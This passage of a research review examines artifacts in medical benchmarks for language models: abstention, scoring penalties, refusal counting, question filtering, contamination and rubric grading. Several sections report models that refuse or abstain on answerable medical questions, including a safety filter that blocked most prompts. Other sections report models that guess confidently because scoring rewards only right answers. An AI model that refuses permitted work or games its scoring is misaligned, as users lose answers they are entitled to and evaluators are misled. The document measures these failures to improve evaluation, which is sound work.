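Memorization is the explanation closest to the one Bedi and colleagues favour. A model might link a familiar question to a familiar answer and choose wrongly when that answer is removed. Yet a model that remembers the wording of the right answer should easily notice that it is missing. Memorization would reduce accuracy more if the model remembered only loose associations between a type of patient and several plausible options. In the earlier reconstruction experiment, the detectable effect of memorization was only one or two points, compared with falls of 9 to 38 points here. This does not rule out memorization, but there is little direct evidence for it.

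Models may also have learned from exam questions that "None of the above" is seldom right. Exam writers sometimes use it as a filler, as in the question about the vaccine vial monitor, where it was one of the wrong options. None of these studies counted how often it is right in the training questions, but the results for Gemma 3 1B suggest some tendency to avoid it. The model scored only 30.5% on the JAMA cases when the right answer was listed, so it had little knowledge that could draw it to a particular wrong option. It still chose "None of the above" only 7.3% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The wording of the option or its place in the list must have affected the model's choices.

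However, models do seem able to choose "None of the above" when the other options are clearly wrong. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested two models on non-medical questions about images. When the right answer was missing and the wrong ones came from unrelated subjects, as with pictures of dogs, both models chose "None of the above" almost 100% of the time. They did far worse when the wrong options were more plausible.

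The difficulty of the task can explain a large part of the results. To choose "None of the above", a model has to reject every wrong option, so each additional one is another chance to fail. With a single wrong option, GPT-5.2 abstained on 83.8% of the JAMA cases. If it rejected each of three wrong options independently at that rate, it would abstain on 0.838³, or 59%, but it actually abstained on 50.7%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 20%, and the actual figure was 29.8%. Much of the steep fall in abstention would therefore occur even in a model without the growing avoidance of abstention that Guo and colleagues describe.

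Difficulty can't be the only cause, because GPT-5.2's abstention rate also halved when only the wording of the abstention option changed. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) also points to other causes, using questions that each model had reliably answered when the right option was present. With that option removed, GPT-5 still chose an invalid one 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4% of the time. Across all the questions, the rate for the main models ranged from 9.9% to 52.2%, even though the prompt warned them that there might be no valid option. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 therefore usually reject a list of wrong answers on questions they can solve, and when they don't, a lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

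## How do prompts, training rewards and scoring rules shape measured abstention?

Ordinary accuracy gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when it is unsure will score higher than an equally knowledgeable model that declines. Prompts and training can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. An abstention rate therefore depends on the test and the training as well as on what the model knows.

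### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × c

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when this expression is above zero, which means that

p > c / (1 + c)

The table applies the rule to four penalties. The last three columns give the average score per question for a model that answers.

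| Penalty c | Answering pays above | Blind guess among four options | Guess between two options | 90% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.90 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0 | +0.33 | +0.87 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.50 | 0 | +0.80 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.00 | −1.00 | +0.60 |

If a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero and wrong answers carry no penalty, even a blind guess scores better on average than abstaining. With a penalty of 1/3 point, a blind guess among four options averages zero, but a model that can rule out one option still gains by guessing. With a penalty of 3 points, answering beats abstaining on average only when the model's chance of being correct is above 75%. A test can set the same threshold without a penalty by giving 0.75 points for abstaining.

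The rule only helps a model whose confidence roughly matches its accuracy. Suppose a model is 80% confident on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. With a penalty of 3, it would answer them all and lose 0.6 points per question on average (0.6 − 0.4 × 3). A penalised score therefore measures self-assessment as well as medical knowledge.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. The explanation starts with pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that mentions them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, their theory predicts that a newly pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text has no errors.

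Later training removes many of these errors, but developers also use accuracy scores to choose between methods and versions. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice when a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade this way. These are general benchmarks, but the usual scores on MedQA and MedMCQA follow the same rule. Kalai and colleagues list several human exams that instead penalise wrong answers, or used to, including India's NEET, a medical entrance exam, and older versions of the American SAT.

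The proof shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but not how much of a particular model's guessing comes from its developers' pursuit of accuracy. Measuring that would require comparing models that developers had trained and selected under different scoring rules.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of an earlier paper, appeared in Nature. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

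### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, because a model cannot adjust to a penalty it has no information about. When the prompt stated the rule, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini. Its lower accuracy under the usual prompt therefore came at least partly from caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also tested on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using scoring rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. (The 2025 version gives the penalty for a 75% confidence threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The models abstained more as the penalty rose, so they responded to the stated rule. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

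These scores improved when the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. With the ordinary prompt, this check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. With the scoring rule in the prompt, it raised the score at every penalty above zero. The score also rose at a penalty of zero, but there the researchers used a different check that picked the better of the two answers, so that gain did not come from abstaining.

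Models with negative scores on SimpleQA could still score above zero on a medical exam, because SimpleQA is much harder for them than MedQA. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, a model that answers everything and gets 90% right earns 0.6 points per question.

### Too much abstention

Adding an "Unknown" option can make models abstain on questions they could have answered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 true-or-false logic questions, first with only those two answers and then with "Unknown" as a third. With the extra option, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

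Ling and colleagues then repeated the questions on which the models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers conclude that the models could answer these questions but had chosen "Unknown" because it was offered.

The 66% includes lucky guesses. A model that answered 32% of the questions correctly without guessing, and had a 50% chance of guessing each of the others, would also score 66% (32 + 68/2). On this simple assumption, the models had no better than an even chance on about two thirds of the questions they declined. Whether they abstained too much also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Answering at 66% accuracy gains an average of 0.32 points per question if the penalty is 1 point, but loses 0.36 if it is 3.

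A model that answered "Unknown" here may also have been making a wrong logical judgment rather than expressing doubt. The two datasets behind the test contain other questions whose recorded answer is "Unknown" because the premises neither prove nor disprove the statement. When the models were asked why they had abstained, their explanations cited the question rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time, which is consistent with this interpretation.

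Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with unrelated words such as "Triangular" and "Cerulean", and the models chose these almost as often. They take this as evidence that the mere presence of a third option triggers abstention. But one model's output described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty", so the model may have been uncertain and chosen the only option that could express that.

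The effect almost disappeared on medical exam questions. The researchers added "Unknown" to 500 four-option questions from MedQA.

| Model | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.2% | 92.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82.8% | 79.9% | 2.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 97.1% | 94.3% | 1.0% |

Accuracy fell by more than the abstention rate in all three cases, so abstention alone cannot explain the losses. The rest of each loss must come from additional wrong answers, perhaps due to ordinary variation between runs. The low abstention rates agree with CLEAR and MedAbstain, in which leading models rarely declined medical questions.

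Training can create a much stronger tendency to abstain. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, studied small models, with 135 million to 3.8 billion parameters, that were trained on the outputs of larger ones. When the training data included refusals, even as few as 1%, the models chose an abstention option on most science questions. The highest rate was 95%, although abstaining was never correct on this test. Without the option, the same models were as accurate as before the training. Testing them only with the option would therefore badly underestimate how many questions they could answer correctly.

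Rath mainly studies a test of social bias, where abstention can make a model look fairer than it is. On questions where the text pointed away from the stereotype, one model seemed to rely on stereotypes 20 points less often after training. But the share of these questions it answered fell from 99% to 60%, and among those it answered, the improvement was less than 5 points. A medical error rate can fall in the same way if a model answers fewer questions without becoming more reliable on those it answers.

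### Training that rewards only right answers

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward for each correct final answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how such models handle questions that have no definite answer. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that are unanswerable because of missing facts, false premises or other problems. Its main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

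The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average after the reasoning training. Giving s1.1 more tokens for reasoning made it more accurate on answerable questions but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on one set of maths problems. The written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer.

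Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward reduces abstention because it favours definite answers. They tested copies of Tülu 3 that its developers had published after each stage of training, and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, which supports this explanation. A prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, so some of the failures to abstain came from the instructions.

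On MediQ, the medical dataset in AbstentionBench, recall was close to zero for some models, but all the models date from 2024 or early 2025. Reasoning does not always reduce caution. The two reasoning models did best in Bedi and colleagues' test with "None of the other answers". That test listed the correct response as an option, while a model in AbstentionBench usually has to point out the problem itself.

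### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can also reward abstention directly. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on MedMCQA questions with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. The reward for abstaining, r, varied between training runs. Answering then pays when p − (1 − p) is greater than r, or

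p > (1 + r) / 2

The table gives this threshold and the results for Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B.

| Reward r | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
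| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

The results closely match the arithmetic. At r = −0.5, a blind guess among the four medical options earns as much as abstaining, and neither model abstained. Granite answered 46.8% of questions correctly before training. If a model with that accuracy cannot tell which answers it knows, it should answer every question when the threshold is below 46.8% and none when it is above. Granite came close to this, with its abstention rate rising from 7% to 78% and then 100%.

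Qwen was more selective. Before training, without the option to abstain, it was right on 67.5% of questions. After training with r = 0.3, it was right on 82% of the questions it answered (48.0 out of 58.3). If it had abstained at random, that share would have stayed near 67.5%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage has a sampling error of up to 10 points in either direction.

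Whether the training improved Qwen depends on the scoring rule. The next table applies the four penalties from the start of this section to both versions.

| Penalty c | Qwen before training, points per 100 questions | Qwen trained with r = 0.3, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5 | 48.0 |
| 1/3 | 56.7 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 35.0 | 37.7 |
| 3 | −30.0 | 17.1 |

The original version scores almost 20 points higher than the trained version on ordinary accuracy, but 47 points lower when each wrong answer carries a penalty of 3. The trained version scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.9. A hospital that considers a wrong answer much worse than no answer would prefer the trained version, even though it would rank far lower on a standard leaderboard.

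Jha and colleagues also tried teaching Granite to abstain before the reward training. They replaced the answers to a random 30% of the training questions with "I don't know", which taught the model to abstain whether or not it could answer correctly. After reward training with r = −0.25, it abstained on 21% of the test questions and got 49% of the rest right, barely more than the 46.8% it started with.

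One of its abstentions was on a question about which of four syndromes is not associated with pheochromocytoma, a tumour that usually grows in the adrenal gland. The model correctly ruled out two syndromes that are associated with it, but chose "I don't know" instead of guessing between the other two. Such a guess averages zero points under this reward, which is better than abstaining at every negative value of r. The researchers used no positive values in this part of the experiment.

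Granite's abstention on the vaccine vial question, described in the previous section, was more clearly needless. One of the paper's measures, "abstention recall", rewards every abstention, including needless ones, because it divides the number of abstentions by abstentions plus wrong answers. The Granite version that answered nothing would score 100%.

### Refusals and missing answers

How researchers score safety refusals can also change a model's measured accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, turned MedQA cases into everyday questions, such as one about "my brother, a 15-year-old", and let the models reply freely. Llama 3.1 70B refused 633 of 14,000 prompts. The researchers excluded refusals from the accuracy calculation.

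If the model got 80% of the other 13,367 prompts right, its accuracy would be 80% with refusals excluded but 76.4% with refusals counted as errors. A version that Ibrahim and colleagues had trained to sound warmer refused only 50 prompts. If it also got 80% of its answers right, it would score 79.7% with refusals counted as errors. The two versions would tie with refusals excluded, but the warmer one would lead by more than 3 points with refusals counted as errors.

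Some of the 633 replies counted as refusals may have been usable answers. The researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", "as an AI" and "I do not have". That search would also match a reply that gives the right diagnosis and adds "I can't replace your doctor".

Older models refused much more often. In *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) got no answer from Google's PaLM 2 on 26.6% of MedQA prompts because a safety filter blocked them as medical advice. The share rose to 94.4% with one worked example in the prompt and 99.5% with two. The researchers left PaLM 2 out of those two comparisons.

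Most of the accuracy figures exclude unanswered prompts. If the standard MedQA scores do too, that exclusion determines which of two models ranks higher.

| Model | No usable answer | Accuracy on answered questions | Accuracy with missing answers counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 26.6% | 42.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.9% | 35.7% | 33.6% |

PaLM 2 leads by 7 points on the questions that each model answered but trails by 2 points on the whole test. Accuracy on answered questions is the better measure of medical knowledge, provided that the filter did not block mostly hard or mostly easy questions. The whole-test score better reflects what a user would have received.

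Declining can also be the right response. When Schmidgall and colleagues gave GPT-4 a MedQA question with a missing photograph, it replied that it could not decide accurately without the image and asked for more information. A program that looks for an answer letter would treat this reply the same as a blocked prompt.

Refusals now have little effect on the scores of leading models. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, counted a reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information. Across 3,600 replies per model to open-ended questions, the refusal rates were 0.44% for GPT-4o, 0.06% for GPT-5.4, 0.03% for o4-mini and 0% for Gemini 3 Flash. None of the four refused in English. GPT-4o's refusals were mostly in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2%), so some users can face a higher rate than the overall figure. Refusals can also still be common in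 unusual tests, such as the one with missing images, where they pushed GPT-4o's score below chance.

### What a fair report includes

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. Reports should give it alongside accuracy on the answered questions, because a model can raise that accuracy by answering few questions. After training with r = 0, the share of Granite's answers that were correct rose from 46.8% to 71%, but it answered only about one question in five.

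Even these two figures can fail to show an important difference. In the following invented example, two models take a test with 800 answerable questions and 200 unanswerable ones.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of all 1,000 questions | 76% | 76% |
| Accuracy on the answerable questions it answered | 90% | 90% |
| Abstention on answerable questions | 10% | 24% |
| Abstention on unanswerable questions | 80% | 24% |

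Model B abstains equally often whether or not a question has an answer. It gives about 100 fewer right answers than Model A and answers 152 unanswerable questions, compared with Model A's 40. This shows only in the separate abstention rates for answerable and unanswerable questions. Models A and B are hypothetical, but Qwen2.5 7B behaved much like Model B in the MedAbstain tests.

A fair report also gives the exact prompt, including any stated penalty, and lists safety refusals and unreadable replies separately from abstentions. Readers can then apply the penalty that suits their use. A student practising for an exam without negative marking might set it at zero, while a clinic might set it at 3 or higher.

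## How can a medical test be protected from artifacts?

Test makers can delete flawed questions, rewrite them, replace them with new ones, or drop the answer options. Each remedy removes some artifacts but can introduce others.

### Deleting questions that models answer without the image

Asadi and colleagues, who tested models on missing images, also propose a filter called B-Clean. It compares a fixed group of models in four steps:

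1. Each model answers the whole benchmark without the images.
2. The researchers delete every question that at least one model got right.
3. As an optional extra, they train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the deleted questions, then delete any test questions it answers correctly.
4. All the models answer the remaining questions with the images.

They applied B-Clean, without the optional step, to two medical and scientific benchmarks and to MMMU-Pro, a general test with images. The last three columns show accuracy with images before and after filtering.

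| Benchmark | Questions kept | Removed | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 77.0% | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 74.3% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 75.3% | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. The other two models swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that text cues had inflated the original rankings. But after filtering, they were only about ten questions apart on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro, both well within sampling error.

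B-Clean also deletes questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The filter would therefore remove about half of a test that had no text cues, so the 77% for MicroVQA is not the share of questions with usable cues.

The filter also favours models that were not used to build it. It deletes every question that the three candidates answered without images, but a fourth model may still answer some of the remaining questions from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing the filtered scores with those of other models.

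### A score far below chance

Wang and colleagues built the MedQA-MM set from 4,432 questions in three medical image benchmarks. They kept 1,000, partly by scoring how difficult each question was and how much it depended on the image. They also repaired or removed questions with known shortcuts.

Models given only the question text and options scored 5.2% on the new set, whereas random guessing would give roughly 20%. The score is this low because the selection favoured questions that models had failed, so it does not show that the text is free of cues.

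Suppose a model guesses on 1,000 five-option questions without seeing the images and gets 200 right. If researchers delete those 200 and the model repeats its earlier answers, it will score 0% on the other 800, even though those questions are unchanged. A different model, whose guesses weren't used to decide which questions to delete, could still score 20% or more.

The 5.2% is therefore too low to be a neutral baseline. An image that only made the models change their answers at random would raise the score to about 20%. With the image, the question and the options, the models scored 26.6%, which is 21 points above the baseline but only about 7 points above chance.

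The models did slightly better with just the image and the options (28.5%) than when they also had the question text. Selection could also explain this, because a filter that keeps questions whose text led models to wrong answers makes the text look harmful. To look for direct evidence, Wang and colleagues had an AI judge review 300 wrong answers. It found that the question text had contributed to 32 of them, and medical experts agreed with 92% of its verdicts on a subset of 100.

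Selecting difficult questions can also raise the share of faulty ones, as with MedQA. In a separate sample of 70 errors on MedQA-MM, experts attributed 29 mainly to problems with the question or data and 36 to the models' mistakes in reading images or reasoning. The sample is too small to estimate the share of faulty questions in the whole set. Wang and colleagues call the set "shortcut-mitigated" rather than shortcut-free.

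### Rewriting the questions

Rewriting keeps questions that a filter would discard. To reduce length cues, Wang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to lengthen one or two wrong options until at least one was clearly longer than the right answer, or to leave the question alone if no safe edit existed. Experts reviewed 150 edits to options, including edits for other cues, and judged that 91 fully reduced the cue, 57 partially reduced it and two failed.

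The length rule creates a new cue because the longest option in a repaired question is always wrong. A model that learned this could rule out one of the five options and guess among the other four, raising its expected score from 20% to 25%. Making the right answer the longest option about as often as each wrong one would avoid this.

Some flaws are hard to repair. Wang and colleagues found 65 cases in which text inside the image revealed or strongly hinted at the answer, but judged that only 15 could be edited directly. In nine others, a visible device such as an implant or tube revealed too much. Erasing the device could have changed the image's medical content, so they recommend leaving such questions out.

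Balepur and colleagues used BenchMarker to check whether earlier repairs to benchmarks had introduced new flaws. MMLU-Pro is a harder revision of MMLU with extra wrong answer options written by language models. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The table shows the share of questions with each flaw, as judged by AI models.

| Revision | Flaw | Before | After |
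|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | implausible distractors | 7% | 17% |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | more than one right answer | 10% | 22% |
| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | more than one right answer | 18% | 4% |
| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | grammar does not match between question and options | 68% | 79% |

One MMLU-Pro question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The recorded answer is "zero", but a language model added the distractor "does not change", which means the same thing. Ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, and some of that drop must come from faults like this one.

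The new distractors may be no worse than the old ones. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question instead of four, so about three times as many distractors could be faulty. If 10% of questions with three distractors have a second right answer, then about 27% of questions with nine equally good distractors would have one (1 − 0.9³). The same calculation for implausible distractors gives about 20%. Both figures are slightly above the rates BenchMarker found.

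Asking a model to fix flawed test questions did not remove all the flaws. Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a Qwen model to rewrite TruthfulQA questions, giving them a list of each question's writing errors. The share of questions with at least two errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new error. TruthfulQA is a general benchmark, so the rates for medical questions could differ. Rewritten medical questions probably need at least as much checking, because a small change in wording can make a second treatment an acceptable answer.

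### New questions

To stay ahead of models' training data, some recent medical benchmarks add new cases regularly and record their dates.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects cases every week from four online medical communities where verified physicians answer questions. The date of the original post shows whether a case is newer than a model's training data. By early 2026, the benchmark had 2,756 cases in English and Chinese, dating back to January 2023. Models answer in free text, and GPT-5.2 had the best score, 39.2%.

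Of the 38 models tested, 32 scored lower on cases posted after their training cutoff than on the full set. The largest drop was about 4 points. Yan and colleagues also tested some models on cases from January 2026, with and without access to retrieved medical literature.

| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
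| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.4% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

Yan and colleagues say the lower scores on newer cases confirm pervasive contamination, but outdated medical knowledge or harder cases would also lower scores. The agreement among 32 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because many were tested on the same recent cases, and one difficult batch would lower all their scores. Retrieval recovered much of the loss for three of the models in the table, which suggests the models lacked knowledge. But the comparison does not include retrieval on the older cases, where it might have helped just as much.

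In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use published case reports instead of forum posts, and they plan to renew the test twice a year. The first edition has 1,407 cases from reports published in the first half of 2025. Each case has a series of ten-option questions that follow the patient from the first visit to later treatment. The best model had a case accuracy of 35.7%, below that of chief physicians. In a pilot study, GPT-5 scored 45.0% on cases from before its training cutoff and nearly 10 points lower on later ones.

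Case accuracy is probably much lower than ordinary accuracy. The name suggests that a model must answer every question in a case correctly. If so, a model that gets 80% of individual questions right would complete only about 35% of cases, because cases average 4.7 questions (0.8^4.7). The score is therefore not comparable with 95% on MedQA.

Newly written questions can still contain familiar kinds of artifacts. OpenAI's o3 wrote, criticised and screened the LiveClin questions before 239 physicians helped check them. It was also one of the leading models on the finished test, and patterns in its own writing may have helped it. In LiveMedBench, a small Qwen model turns each physician's advice into grading criteria, which can therefore include mistakes made by either the physician or the model.

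New questions can also end up in the training data of later models. The LiveClin questions are public, so a model trained in late 2026 could have read both the questions and the original case reports. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend releasing dated questions on a schedule, reporting a separate score for each model on questions newer than that model, and keeping some questions private. They also suggest rewriting any new question that several models can reconstruct from its options. This check would catch some memorised questions, but it would mostly catch questions that are easy to infer, since inference explained most reconstructions in their study.

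### Private questions

Keeping questions private slows their spread into training data, but it also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. MedHELM, a suite of 121 clinician-validated medical tasks, relies largely on restricted datasets. Warner and colleagues object that these restrictions prevent other researchers from repeating its evaluations. The audit that found that figures were missing from MedQA questions was possible because anyone could compare the questions with their originals.

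Keeping test questions private also does not remove patterns in how people wrote them. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, the chest X-ray benchmark, and it still did well on the private held-out questions.

### Written answers and rubrics

Written answers remove the cues in the options and leave room to ask for a missing fact, but they need a grader, which in large benchmarks is usually another language model.

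HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known example in medicine. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), it has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 checks each reply against the conversation's list of criteria, called a rubric, and each criterion the reply meets adds or subtracts points.

Suppose a rubric for a child with a stomach virus gives 10 points for naming the likely cause, 6 for advice on fluids and 4 for listing warning signs. It subtracts 8 points for recommending antibiotics. A reply that names the cause, gives advice on fluids and recommends antibiotics earns 8 of the 20 available points, or 40%.

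Researchers check the grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts. The next table uses macro F1, which combines accuracy on criteria that a reply meets with accuracy on criteria it does not. A perfect match scores 1. The studies used different samples and methods, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Test and grader | Grader and physicians | Physicians with one another |
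|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Part of HealthBench, several graders | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| LiveMedBench, GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The first row comes from *MeditronFO* (2026), which presents a method for building medical models, and the second from *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a score of 0.709 for the original GPT-4.1 grader, roughly as good as the agreement between physicians. That is a modest standard, because physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 judgments that at least two of them had made.

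Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer conversations might reduce disagreement, though these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians' scores for the same reply differed by an average of 23.5 points out of 100. Random differences like these largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, but a grader's consistent strictness or leniency does not. Every grader tested for *JHealthBench-L* was stricter than the physicians' agreed verdicts. Gemma 4 31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation. The difference between the two graders varied with the type of criterion, so no single correction can convert one grader's scores into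 the other's. Warner and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 mini as the grader to save time and money, so their HealthBench scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

### Longer answers and unnoticed errors

*EvidenceAgentBench* lists known biases of AI judges, including preferences for long answers and for their own output. Having a judge check one criterion at a time probably helps. In a test on 50 LiveMedBench cases, rubric-based scores correlated with physicians' scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for a judge that gave one overall score. The second judge scored generously, which Yan and colleagues attribute partly to a preference for long answers.

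However, a rubric can reward length even if its grader doesn't prefer longer replies. In the stomach virus example, a longer reply that adds the warning signs gains 4 points, and other extra statements lose no points unless they meet a negative criterion. OpenAI's newer *HealthBench Professional*, based on clinicians' conversations with ChatGPT, subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, so a reply of 4,000 characters would lose about 6 points. OpenAI chose the conversations partly because they were difficult for its own current models. This selection could make other companies' models look better by comparison.

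Rubrics can also miss dangerous mistakes. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took o3's answers to three rubric-based medical benchmarks and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. Clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers from HealthBench, two reviewers to a pair. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet both versions often received the same rubric score, including in one example where the altered answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose.

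The rubrics worked best when a criterion checked the exact fact that was wrong. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues graded pairs of correct and incorrect answers with very specific rubrics. When they removed the criteria that checked facts, the share of the hardest pairs that tied rose from 3.6% to 39%. Physicians cannot anticipate every error, so a reply with a high rubric score contains the expected advice but may still contain something unsafe.

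### A worked audit

Wang and colleagues, who built MedQA-MM, recommend that benchmark makers publish scores for partial inputs along with the full score, and record which questions they have repaired. Similar checks can be applied to a text-only exam. Suppose a company reports that its model scored 90.0% on 1,000 four-option questions, and an independent team audits the result.

The team repeats the test with the full input and the published prompt. The model gets 900 questions right and 88 wrong, refuses eight, and gives four replies that the grading program cannot read. A person reads those four and finds three right answers, which raises the score to 90.3%.

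The model scores 42% when it is given only the answer options. If it knew 83.3% of the answers and got 42% of the rest right from cues, it would score 90.3% on the full test, compared with 87.5% if it guessed the rest at random. Cues could therefore add about 3 points, if they work equally well on questions the model does not know. Some of the 42% score may come from medical knowledge that helped the model infer the hidden question.

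In one study, a model answered each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time. Average accuracy barely changed, but the model was right in all four orders on 84% of the questions. When it answered four times in the published order, it was right every time on 87%. Most of the inconsistency is therefore ordinary variation between runs, and reordering adds about 3 points.

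The team replaces the right answer with "None of the other answers" in 200 questions, then drops 60 of them because a physician finds another option acceptable. The model chooses the new option in 91 of the remaining 140, or 65%. As a control, the team restores the right answer to these questions and replaces a distractor with "None of the other answers". The model then wrongly chooses that option in only seven. The model can often recognise that the right answer is missing, but about a third of the time it picks a wrong treatment or diagnosis instead.

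**Flawed items and refusals.** Physicians review all 1,000 questions, not just the model's errors, and judge 70 unfit.

| Result | All questions | Unfit questions | Sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 903 | 56 | 847 |
| Wrong | 88 | 8 | 80 |
| Refused | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Unreadable | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 70 | 930 |
| Accuracy | 90.3% | 80.0% | 91.1% |

Six of the eight refusals were on unfit questions. If the model pointed out in those replies that a figure was missing, it responded well, although the original score counted all six as errors.

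The team reports 91.1% on the sound questions, with a sampling error of plus or minus about 2 points, and notes that cues may have contributed up to about 3 points. It lists the 65% for missing answers separately because that test measures a different ability. If a rival model scored 92% on the original test, the team would have to run all the same checks on it before deciding which model was better.
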